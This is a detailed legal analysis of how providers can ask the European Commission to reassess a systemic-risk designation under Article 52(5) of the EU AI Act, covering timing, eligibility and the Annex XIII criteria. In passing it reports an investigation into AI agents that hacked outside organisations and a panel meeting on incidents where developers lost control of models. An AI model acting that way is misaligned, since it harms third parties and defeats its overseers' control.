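# Asking the Commission to reassess a systemic-risk designation under Article 52(5) of the EU AI Act

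## How a model gets systemic-risk status under the AI Act

Article 52(5) of the EU AI Act lets the provider of an AI model ask the European Commission to reassess its decision that the model presents "systemic risk". The provider must wait six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must take the request into account, but it decides whether to reassess the model.

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V, which contains Article 52, concerns the large models on which such products are built. Its duties fall on the "provider". Article 3(3), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as whoever develops a model,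 or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A provider based outside the EU has the same duties. Only the Commission supervises these models, under Article 88, a rule restated in recital 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). (A recital is an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law.) The Commission does this through its AI Office, which is not a separate agency, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission.

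### The three definitions

Article 3(63), as given on springlex.netlify.app's *Article 51* page, defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different downstream applications. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not been placed on the market. It sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training compute) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute. A model can meet these criteria without qualifying, or qualify without meeting them.

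Article 3(65), as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, limits *systemic risk* to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. One inference from the word "specific", read literally, is that a harm that much weaker models cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, however bad it is.

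Systemic-risk status therefore depends largely on the term *high-impact capabilities*. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the same definition. The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep changing, and sets no fixed level of skill.

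### Two ways into the status

A general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of the two conditions in Article 51(1), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks. Since capabilities are hard to measure in advance, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold is a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for counting a model as general-purpose at all. Under recital 111, the count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. Compute is only one approximation of capability under the same recital, and the Commission must amend the threshold under Article 51(3) when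 the state of the art requires it. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

A provider whose model meets point (a) must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. It may include a rebuttal arguing that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite meeting point (a). The Commission says that if it accepts the rebuttal, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it rejects the rebuttal, the provider remains under those duties, which have applied since the model crossed the threshold.

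The FAQ calls point (a) the "compute threshold condition", which is slightly inaccurate because the legal test is capability, and compute only triggers a presumption about it. On the wording of Article 51, a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations still meets point (a) if it is as capable as the best models on the market, though its provider may take longer to notice.

Point (b) is the one that matters for Article 52(5). Here the model gets its status from a Commission decision that it has capabilities or an impact *equivalent* to those under point (a). Article 52(4) supplies the procedure. The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It bases the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, seven factors running from parameter count to number of users, and recital 111 calls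 for an overall assessment of them. (Article 52(1) contains a further power, for models whose providers failed to notify. "Designation" without more refers to a decision under Article 52(4).)

The European Commission explains in a set of questions and answers that this second route exists to catch additional models whose impact equals that of the most advanced ones. It mentions user numbers, scalability and access to tools among the relevant factors. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 operations to train an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download. The model scores below the leading models on most benchmarks, but tens of thousands of European businesses build on it. The presumption does not apply, and point (a) probably doesn't either, but the Commission could still consider designating the model for its impact.

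It is less clear how far a model's reach alone can justify such a decision. Recital 111 treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the definition in Article 3(65) ties every systemic risk to those capabilities.

### What the status costs

Article 53(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on their models, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) exempts providers from the first two duties for models that have a free and open-source licence and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. According to the Commission's FAQ, non-EU providers of such models also don't need an authorised representative in the Union.

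These exemptions disappear once a model has systemic-risk status. The company in the example above would start with a copyright policy and a training summary, and after a designation it would owe the full documentation as well. It would then also have the duties of Article 55, which apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk:

- It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
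- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- It must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft, misuse and malfunction.

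A provider can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook, or by some other means that it justifies to the Commission.

Behind the duties stand fines. The summary of penalties in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the ceiling in Article 101(1) at 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million. This ceiling applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, so a designation does not raise it. What a designation does is add duties that the provider can breach, and the added ones are the expensive ones. (That last comparison is an inference from what the duties involve; a copyright policy costs less than a programme of adversarial testing.)

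### The wording of Article 52(5)

A provider that thinks its designated model no longer belongs in the systemic-risk category can ask the Commission to reassess the designation under Article 52(5). The European Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces all four sentences of that paragraph.

Under the first sentence of Article 52(5), a provider whose model the Commission has designated "pursuant to paragraph 4" may make a reasoned request for reassessment. The Commission must take the request into account but is free to decide whether to reassess. If it does, it examines whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks on the basis of the Annex XIII criteria.

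A provider's request for reassessment must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision. The provider may make the request at the earliest six months after that decision. If the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider may ask again at the earliest six months after the decision to maintain it.

How useful the procedure is to a provider depends on four things: who may ask and when, what question the Commission reopens, what makes a reason objective, detailed and new, and how the Commission must respond. Article 52 does not define "new" or set a deadline for the Commission's answer. Recital 111 is little help. Its last sentence repeats the right to make a reasoned request and the Commission's freedom to decide, but omits the requirements to give new reasons and to wait six months after designation. A provider could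 not rely on that omission to avoid either requirement, because under general EU law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

### The position in December 2026

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

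The EU amended the Act between the two August dates. Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, aims to simplify the Act's implementation. It did not change Articles 51 or 52. The Commission's online edition of the Act labels passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and neither article has a label.

A second measure from the same month, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets detailed procedural rules only for evaluations of models under Article 92 and fines under Article 101. The rules include at least 21 days for a provider to answer preliminary findings before a fine, and access to the Commission's file. The regulation does not cover designations or reassessment requests.

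The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets Chapter V. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, they cover designation, rebuttals and reassessment as well as basic terms. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider can expect the AI Office to follow them, and can argue in court that they are wrong.

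Enforcement has begun. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. In October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Neither the requests nor the investigation designates a model as having systemic risk.

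On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and other intermediaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That designation does not give any model systemic-risk status under the AI Act, and Article 52(5) does not apply to it.

Searches of the web and news coverage up to early December 2026 found no designations under Article 52(4), either in official sources or in the press. Those searches did not target reassessment requests separately. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists Article 52(5) requests among the documents that providers must submit through EU SEND, its confidential filing platform. A provider could therefore file a request without the public knowing, but the request would need a designation at least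 six months old, and no such designation is publicly known.

The same searches found no published list of models with systemic risk. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to have one published and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. The lack of a list is little evidence of whether the Commission has designated any models, because the list should also include models that got their status under point (a), and the AI Office already treats some providers as having models with systemic risk, judging by Mätzler's account of the August questions.

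## Who may ask for a reassessment, and when

Article 52(5) allows only the provider of a designated model to request a reassessment, so a company that builds on the model, a competitor or a national authority cannot request one. The Commission must also have designated the model "pursuant to paragraph 4". This excludes every model that got its status simply by crossing the compute threshold, which is probably most systemic-risk models.

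### Four routes into the status

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) distinguish two kinds of designation from the status a model gets through its own capabilities. A provider can be in one of four positions if a failed rebuttal is counted separately.

| How the model got its status | When the extra duties start | Chance to contest the status at the outset | Access to Article 52(5) |
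|---|---|---|---|
| The provider notified a model above the compute threshold | When the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) | A rebuttal, sent with the notification | No |
| The provider notified, and the Commission rejected its rebuttal under Article 52(3) | At the same point, since a rebuttal suspends nothing | Already used | No |
| The provider failed to notify, and the Commission designated the model under Article 52(1) | At the same point, possibly long before the designation | A hearing before the decision | No |
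| The Commission designated the model under Article 52(4) | When the Commission informs the provider of the designation | A hearing before the decision | Yes, after six months |

The last column is based on the wording of Article 52(5) and on paragraph 47 of the guidelines, which agree. The hearings are an inference from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives people a right to be heard before an adverse decision. The guidelines mention that right only in connection with rebuttals.

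A provider that notifies the Commission and sends no rebuttal never receives a decision about its model's status, which follows directly from Article 51. If the provider sends a rebuttal and the Commission rejects it, the rejection is a decision, but it confirms a status the model already had.

If a model crosses the threshold in January, but the Commission finds out and designates it under Article 52(1) only in October, its provider has already been subject to the extra duties for nine months. The provider has probably breached several of them and also faces a possible fine for failing to notify the Commission. A provider whose model is designated under Article 52(4) has no earlier breaches of these duties, because they didn't apply until the Commission notified it of the designation.

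The legal basis that the Commission cites in its decision therefore matters a good deal. Article 52(4) does not limit designation to models below the compute threshold, so on its wording the Commission could perhaps use it for an unnotified model above the threshold as well. That provider would then have access to Article 52(5), which it would lack if the Commission had relied on Article 52(1). (This is an inference. The guidelines assign failures to notify to Article 52(1) and do not discuss any overlap.)

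According to paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the Commission may accept a provider's rebuttal and still designate the same model later based on the Annex XIII criteria. The provider could then request a reassessment under Article 52(5), like any other provider designated under Article 52(4).

### Designation after a scientific panel alert

A provider designated under Article 52(4) has the same right to request reassessment whether or not a qualified alert from the scientific panel preceded the designation. An alert affects the procedure before designation, and the rules on alerts are more detailed than Article 52(5).

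The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) puts the panel's first meeting shortly before August 2026. A designation based on a panel alert could not have come before the panel was appointed, so the six-month wait after such a designation could not have ended before December 2026.

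The European Commission's *Article 90* page lists two grounds for an alert. Under point (a), the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Under point (b), it suspects that a model meets the Article 51 conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. Article 52(4) refers only to alerts under point (a), although point (b) looks like the more natural basis for a designation. This probably has little effect in practice, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, and nothing in Article 52 prevents it from doing so after an alert under point (b).

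*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. The alert must name a contact point at the provider and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks from the day the alert is complete to process it. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks start only once it has that information. The Office must either launch one of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 (requests for information, evaluations of the model, requests for corrective measures) or close the alert. Designation is not one of those measures, so a closed alert doesn't rule it out, at least on the wording, and an alert that leads to an evaluation may not result in designation.

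On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. An alert needs the majority vote, so the meeting alone does not count as one.

Article 52(5) gives the panel no role in a reassessment. The AI Office could still consult it, since advising on the classification of models is one of the panel's general tasks, but a provider has no right to demand a consultation.

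### Is the limit to Article 52(4) fair?

The case for a strict reading starts with the words "pursuant to paragraph 4". An early 2024 version of the clause, on Algolia's *Article 52b* page, already contained them, so they are not a late drafting error. The rest of Article 52(5) fits this reading too. The six months run from "the designation decision", and a provider that only notified its model has no such decision. The reassessment uses the Annex XIII criteria, which are the basis for designations under Article 52(4). A model above the threshold has its status for a different reason, which a favourable finding under Annex XIII would not remove.

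Providers of threshold models also have their own procedure, the rebuttal. The European Commission's guidelines put the two procedures under separate headings, one for contesting classification and one for contesting designation. On this view, the legislator gave each group one remedy, and no provider can use both.

A provider submits a rebuttal with its notification, often before training has finished, and the Commission judges whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". A reassessment concerns what has changed since. Suppose two models are both far behind the leading ones by 2030. The first was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and its provider notified the Commission in 2027. The second was trained with 4 × 10^24, and the Commission designated it in the same year. Only the second model's provider can ask for a reassessment, even if the first model is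 the weaker of the two by then.

A second notification would give it another chance, but the guidelines seem to rule that out. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An updated version is the same model, so its provider has nothing new to notify and no occasion for a new rebuttal. (The last step is an inference; the guidelines do not address repeat rebuttals.)

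A provider would have difficulty arguing that the status has lapsed by itself. Paragraph 38 of the guidelines confirms that the level of high-impact capabilities changes, but a model's training compute never goes down. The presumption in Article 51(2) therefore continues to apply, and the Act provides no later occasion for rebutting it. A provider that stopped complying would risk a fine by relying on its own reading of the law.

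Under the general EU law principle of equal treatment, the legislator may not treat comparable situations differently without an objective justification. The rebuttal only partly justifies the difference here, because a provider facing designation under Article 52(4) should also get a hearing at the outset, and then gets the reassessment procedure as well. A better justification is that the Commission had to prove its case for designation through an overall assessment of several criteria, while the threshold model has its status under a simple rule. Designations therefore depend more on judgement and may need revisiting more often. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this justification, but EU courts generally leave the legislator wide discretion in technically complex fields.

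The text favours the strict reading. It leaves hardly any room for another reading where a provider notified the Commission, with or without a rebuttal, because the Commission has not designated that provider's model. A court can use the principle of equal treatment to choose between two possible meanings of a clause, but this provider would have to argue that the clause is invalid.

A provider designated under Article 52(1) has a somewhat better argument. The Commission did designate its model, and paragraph 1 arguably just mentions a power that paragraph 4 sets out in detail. Recital 113, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page, extends the power to models that had previously "not been known" as well as to those whose providers failed to notify. This slightly weakens the objection that a company that hid its model deserves no favours, since some of these providers may have made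 an honest mistake in estimating their compute. Still, the guidelines treat Article 52(1) and Article 52(4) as separate grounds for designation and mention only the latter when they explain who may request reassessment. A provider that takes the wider view should expect the AI Office to refuse.

Excluded providers have few other options. The Commission can raise the compute threshold under Article 51(3), which would remove the presumption for every model below the new figure, but no provider can compel it to do so. A provider can also write to the Commission and ask it to look again, though this would not be a request under Article 52(5). EU courts have accepted that substantial new facts can justify re-examining a decision that has become final. That case law might apply to a provider whose rebuttal was rejected, since the rejection is a decision the Commission could re-examine.

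### When the first six months start and end

The Act does not specify whether the first six months start when the Commission adopts the designation decision or when it notifies the provider. Adoption is the more literal reading, because a decision exists and has a date once the Commission adopts it. Notification fits better with the rest of the system, because under the EU treaties a decision addressed to a particular company takes effect on notification, and according to the guidelines the duties start then too.

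Adoption and notification of the designation decision will usually be a few days apart. A provider can avoid the question of which date applies by counting from notification, which never comes before adoption. The only downside is a short delay, since Article 52(5) sets no deadline for requests.

The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the general rules for counting the six months. The day of the event does not count, so if the Commission notifies a decision on 1 March, the period begins at the start of 2 March. A period in months ends with the last hour of the day that has the same date as "the day which initiates the period". If that phrase means the day of the event, the six months run to the end of 1 September, and the first day after them is 2 September. If it means the first day that counts, the period ends a day later, and the first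 day after it is 3 September. The first reading seems right, because it gives exactly six months rather than six months and a day.

The earliest date could also be 1 September itself. In ordinary speech, 1 September is six months after 1 March, and "at the earliest" can be read to mean that date. Under Article 5 of the 1971 regulation, a person who may act on a specified date may do so from the first hour of that day.

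The start of the six months could also be affected by Article 12 of the procedural regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. Article 12 applies the 1971 rules to time limits under the AI Act, except that periods begin on the next *working* day after the event. If the Commission notified a designation on Friday 5 March 2027, the six months would start on Monday 8 March under Article 12, rather than on Saturday. Article 12 refers to time limits under the AI Act generally, but the regulation covers only evaluations and fines, so it is more likely that the ordinary 1971 rules govern a reassessment request.

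This should matter only to a provider that wants to file on the first day, and filing then rather than a few days later gains it almost nothing.

### After the Commission has answered

The second wait starts only if the Commission has completed a reassessment and kept the designation.

The Commission may also decline to reassess, and Article 52(5) sets no waiting period after such a refusal. Read literally, the provision allows the provider to send another request the next day, because the first six-month wait has already ended and the second starts only when the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation.

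One could object that this produces a strange result. A provider whose arguments the Commission examined in full has to wait six months, while one whose request didn't even justify an examination can return at once. The Commission might therefore want to apply the second wait to refusals by analogy. The literal reading is more convincing, though. The wait restricts a right that the Act grants, and the legislator tied it expressly to one kind of decision. There is also some sense in the difference: after a full reassessment, the provider has had its answer on the merits and the AI Office has spent considerable effort on it, while neither is true of a refusal. And the Commission hardly needs the extra protection, since it can refuse a repeated request as easily as it refused the original. (All of this is inference from the wording; the guidelines merely restate the rule for maintained designations.)

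An immediate second request will seldom be worth sending unless the provider has something to add, because the same file would probably get the same reply. If the Commission refused because the evidence was too weak, better evidence for the same change might be enough.

The Commission may also take a long time to reply, since it has no deadline for deciding whether to reassess or for completing a reassessment. By contrast, providers have two weeks for a notification, and the AI Office has two weeks for a panel alert. The Commission has a general duty under Article 41 of the Charter to handle matters within a reasonable time, but this sets no fixed deadline.

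The missing deadline also affects how often a provider can ask. If each reassessment maintains the designation, the shortest interval between requests is six months plus the time the Commission takes, so a provider can ask every nine months if a reassessment takes three months, but only every fifteen if it takes nine. The clause does not stop a provider from sending further evidence while a request is pending, which may be more useful than preparing the next request if the reassessment is slow.

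### A worked calendar

Suppose the Commission designates the widely used open-weight model from the earlier example and notifies its provider on Monday 1 March 2027. The date of the Commission's answer is also invented, because no rule sets it.

| Date | What happens | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Commission notifies the designation, and the extra duties begin | Guidelines, paragraph 46 |
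| 11 May 2027 | The time for challenging the designation in court runs out | Two months plus ten days |
| 1 September 2027 | The provider can make its first request (3 September on the most cautious count) | Article 52(5) and Regulation 1182/71 |
| 1 December 2027 | The Commission completes a reassessment and notifies the provider that it maintains the designation | Assumed |
| 1 June 2028 | The provider can make its next request (3 June on the most cautious count) | Article 52(5) and Regulation 1182/71 |

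The deadline for challenging a decision in court follows separate rules. The EU treaties allow two months. Under Article 58 of the General Court's rules of procedure, quoted in a Court of Justice judgment available on the legal database Lexploria, a period in months ends on the same day of the month as the event. This is clearer than the wording of the 1971 regulation and gives 1 May. A fixed extension "on account of distance" adds ten days wherever the applicant is based, and a party to another case on Lexploria refers to a period of "2 months and 10 days". The deadline is therefore Tuesday, 11 May 2027. The General Court (2024) observes the official holidays of Luxembourg, where it sits, but that day isn't one of them.

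The provider's deadline for going to court passes almost four months before it can ask for a reassessment, so it cannot wait for the Commission's response before deciding whether to sue. A provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the start has to go to court by May, because in September it can only argue that something has changed.

If the Commission had instead refused on 1 December 2027 to open a reassessment, the 2028 date would not apply. On the literal reading, the provider could file again on 2 December. If the Commission had not replied by then, the original request would still be pending. Without a decision, no second waiting period would have begun.

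Under the 1971 regulation, if the last month of the period has no matching date, the period ends with the last day of that month. For a designation on 31 August 2027, the six months therefore end with 29 February 2028.

### Reasons for the wait, and early requests

The Act does not explain why a provider has to wait six months. The most likely reason is that the Commission has just examined the model and should not have to do so again within weeks. The wait also separates reassessment from an appeal, because without it a provider could immediately resubmit its objections to the designation to the AI Office as a request for reassessment. And since the request must rest on reasons that have arisen since the designation, a provider will often have few to offer after only one or two months.

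But if a request without new reasons fails anyway, and the Commission is free to refuse even a good one, the wait adds little protection and delays the providers with the best cases. If the provider in the calendar above loses nearly all its business users to a competitor two months after the designation, it has a new and objective reason to ask, which it can document in detail. It must still meet all its duties until September before it may even send the request. That delay matters in a field that changes from month to month.

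No comparable waiting period applies when the change goes the other way. Under paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines, a provider whose rebuttal succeeded must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. Caution is a reason to examine early requests for reassessment sceptically, because missing a dangerous model is worse than supervising a harmless one for a few months too long, but it doesn't obviously justify refusing to receive them. A shorter wait, or an exception for drastic changes, would have served the same purpose with less burden on providers.

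Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify what happens to a request that arrives too early. The Commission would most likely reject it as inadmissible without considering the reasons. It might instead keep the request and treat it as filed on the first permitted day, which would be sensible if it were only a day or two early, but a provider has no right to insist on that. The safe course is to send the request again once the six months are over.

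An early request should do no lasting harm. The Act does not limit the number of requests, and a rejection for being early does not start the second wait, because it is not a decision to maintain the designation after a reassessment. An early request may even be useful, since the six-month rule restricts only providers. Under general EU law, the Commission can usually withdraw or amend its own decisions when circumstances change. A provider that loses its users in the second month can therefore tell the AI Office at once and hope that it acts on its own initiative, but the provider cannot demand an answer under Article 52(5) until the wait is over.

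## The question the Commission reassesses

In a reassessment, the Commission examines whether the model "can still be considered to present systemic risks" on the basis of the Annex XIII criteria. The word "still" makes this a question about the present, and mistakes in the original decision remain a matter for the courts. This reading is consistent with paragraph 47 of the Commission's guidelines, under which the provider should explain why its model "no longer" presents systemic risks.

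The examination is probably wider than the request. A provider needs new reasons to ask, but nothing in Article 52(5) confines the Commission to the criteria that those reasons concern, and designation under recital 111 requires an "overall assessment" of the criteria. A provider that reports losing half its users therefore exposes the rest of the model to review as well, including any browsing tool it has added in the meantime. The relevant date is presumably that of the Commission's new decision, so users who return while the AI Office is working on the file count too. (Both points are inferences from the wording; the guidelines discuss neither.)

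Better safety measures probably won't help a request for reassessment. None of the seven criteria in Annex XIII covers safeguards, incident records or compliance, so a provider that installs filters against misuse does its duty under Article 55 without changing how the model measures against them. In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the Commission rejects mitigations as grounds for a rebuttal, because a model with mitigations still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The guidelines don't repeat this for reassessments, but the reasoning applies equally to them.

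### The seven criteria

The first column below summarises Annex XIII as Osborne Clarke reproduces it. The Digital Omnibus left the annex unchanged. The other columns are inferences from how companies build and sell models.

| Criterion | Can it change after designation? | Direction | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Rarely, only if the provider restructures the model | Either | The provider, or anybody if the weights are public |
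| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Only through further training | Size goes up, quality either way | The provider |
| (c) Training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy | Only through further training | Up | The provider; outsiders can estimate it |
| (d) Input and output modalities (text, images, biological sequences), with state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Yes, both the modalities and the thresholds | Modalities usually increase; thresholds probably rise | The provider for the modalities, the Commission for the thresholds |
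| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools | Yes | Either | The provider, independent testers and the AI Office |
| (f) Impact on the internal market through reach, with a presumption from 10,000 registered business users in the Union | Yes, although the presumption may not lapse | Either | The provider and other companies that host the model |
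| (g) Number of registered end-users | Yes | Either | The provider and other companies that host the model |

Parameters, data and compute describe how the provider made the model, and almost nothing that happens later will improve them from its point of view. A request therefore has to rest on measured capability, access to tools, reach, the number of end-users, or a change in the standard that the Commission applies. (Withdrawing a modality is possible too, but few providers will want to stop their model from reading images in order to shed some paperwork.)

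Measured capability can change even if the model doesn't. According to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release. Customers may discover that the model can run a long software project when connected to the right tools, which would raise the estimate of its capability. A better test may also lower the estimate by showing that the model's high scores came from having seen the questions in training.

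Tools are harder to classify. Suppose the provider of a hosted model, which customers can use only through the provider's servers, switches off the model's ability to run code and browse the web. Annex XIII lists the tools a model has access to, so this changes one of the factors. But the Commission could also call it a mitigation, and the provider could quickly reverse it. The argument would probably be stronger if the provider had removed the tools permanently and retested the model without them. For an open-weight model the argument is very weak, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can add tools.

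Much of the evidence should already exist by the time the provider can ask. Annex XI, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to record the model's architecture, parameter count, training data and compute. A provider of a systemic-risk model must also describe its evaluations and their results in detail, so a designated provider has to produce some of the material it can later use to contest the designation. For rebuttals, the guidelines advise providers to support benchmark results with facts such as training techniques, expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can process at once). The same list would be a sensible starting point for a reassessment request.

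### Equivalent capabilities and equivalent impact

Article 51(1)(b) covers models with "capabilities *or* an impact" equivalent to those of the models under point (a). Criteria (a) to (e) mainly concern capabilities, and criteria (f) and (g) impact, although the annex doesn't sort them this way. Since either ground is enough for systemic-risk status, a model can remain designated on one ground even if the provider rebuts the other.

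Suppose the Commission designates a hosted model in March 2027 because of its strong results at autonomous programming and its 14,000 registered business users in the EU. In September the provider submits new independent evaluations, in which the model fails most of the long programming tasks it seemed able to do in March. The number of business users has grown to 15,000. Even if the Commission accepts the evaluations in full, the designation can stand because the model's impact through its business users remains a ground for it. The designation could also stand if the programming results had held up but the number of business users had fallen to 900.

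A provider should therefore start from the reasons in the designation decision and answer every ground on which the Commission relied. That may still not be enough. The question in Article 52(5) is whether the model presents systemic risks, so the Commission could perhaps drop the original ground and maintain the designation on the other one. It would have to hear the provider on the new ground first. (This is an inference from the wording and from the right to be heard.)

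In paragraph 34 of the guidelines, the Commission accepts that a provider can show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities. If the same reasoning applied to reassessments, the Commission could designate a weak but widely used model for its impact, and the provider could then escape the designation by pointing to mediocre benchmark scores.

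The argument probably fails. Paragraph 34 of the guidelines deals with rebuttals, where the provider contests a presumption about capability. Paragraph 45 describes designation differently, as covering "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and the words "or an impact" would add nothing if weak capabilities always ruled out designation. Still, the definition of systemic risk is binding law and the guidelines aren't, so a provider in this position has some basis for making the argument in court.

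There is also a practical case for treating impact separately. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that a widely used chatbot with a political or cultural bias can gradually shift what a society believes, even if its capabilities are far below the frontier. They expect such harms to be less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, since reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes. But they also think these harms are almost certainly happening already. On this view, evidence that a model is weak does little to show that its reach has become harmless.

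### Can the reach presumption lapse?

Under criterion (f), the Commission must presume a high market impact once the model "has been made available" to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If the number of such users falls from 14,000 to 6,000, as in the example, it is unclear whether the presumption still applies.

Read literally, "has been made available" might mean that the count of customers can never fall. The phrase describes something that has already happened, and customers who leave don't undo it. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, so a customer counts once the model has been supplied to them, whether or not they go on using it.

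A cumulative count would produce odd results. If 1,000 businesses signed up every month and each left after a month, the model would meet the presumption after ten months without ever having more than 1,000 customers at once. The criterion is in the present tense (whether the model "has a high impact"), and a business that has closed its account is no longer a registered user in the ordinary sense. A count that could only rise would also fit badly with a procedure for reassessing whether a model still presents systemic risks. The better reading is that the presumption depends on current registrations, but the text is ambiguous enough that a provider shouldn't rely on it.

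Even if the presumption can't lapse, the provider should be able to rebut it. Article 51(2) uses the same words, "shall be presumed", for the compute threshold, and Article 52(2) lets providers contest that presumption. The presumption here also covers only high impact due to reach, which is one factor in an overall assessment. So the choice between the two readings mostly affects who has to prove what. If the presumption has lapsed, the Commission needs its own reasons for thinking that 6,000 business users amount to a high impact; otherwise, the provider must show that they don't.

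Open-weight models raise a further difficulty, because businesses can often download the weights without registering, and the provider can't recall the copies. The Act doesn't define "registered business user". If the term covers only customers registered with the provider, a model that tens of thousands of businesses run on their own computers might never trigger the presumption. If it also covers customers of other companies that host the model, the provider may not know how many there are and can hardly prove that the number has fallen.

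### How to measure reach

The Act prescribes no method for counting users, but the study by Röttger and colleagues proposes one. It belongs to a collection of six external studies that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, announced on 14 October 2025. The studies inform the Commission's work but don't state its position.

The researchers define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, for instance by typing prompts, uploading documents or calling it from their own software. They exclude people who only read an AI-written article or see AI-chosen recommendations, because including them would count nearly every internet user toward the reach of every major model.

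Every company that gives users access to the model would report to the authority each month, whether or not it developed the model. It would count three groups:

- registered users of its apps and websites who sent the model more than a set number of requests that month
- unique internet addresses that did so, where no registration is necessary
- users who did so through an API, the interface by which other software calls the model

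The minimum number of requests should be above one, to exclude people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. An API customer may run an app with a million users of its own, so API figures alone would be far too low. Under the proposal, the company behind the app would therefore report its users too. Some people would be counted twice, but the researchers consider this negligible.

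The authority would then add up the figures for each model and month and compare the total with a trigger. Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach should matter only when a model affects millions of users. They expect that only companies above a threshold in the thousands of users would have to report, which would leave hundreds of companies reporting.

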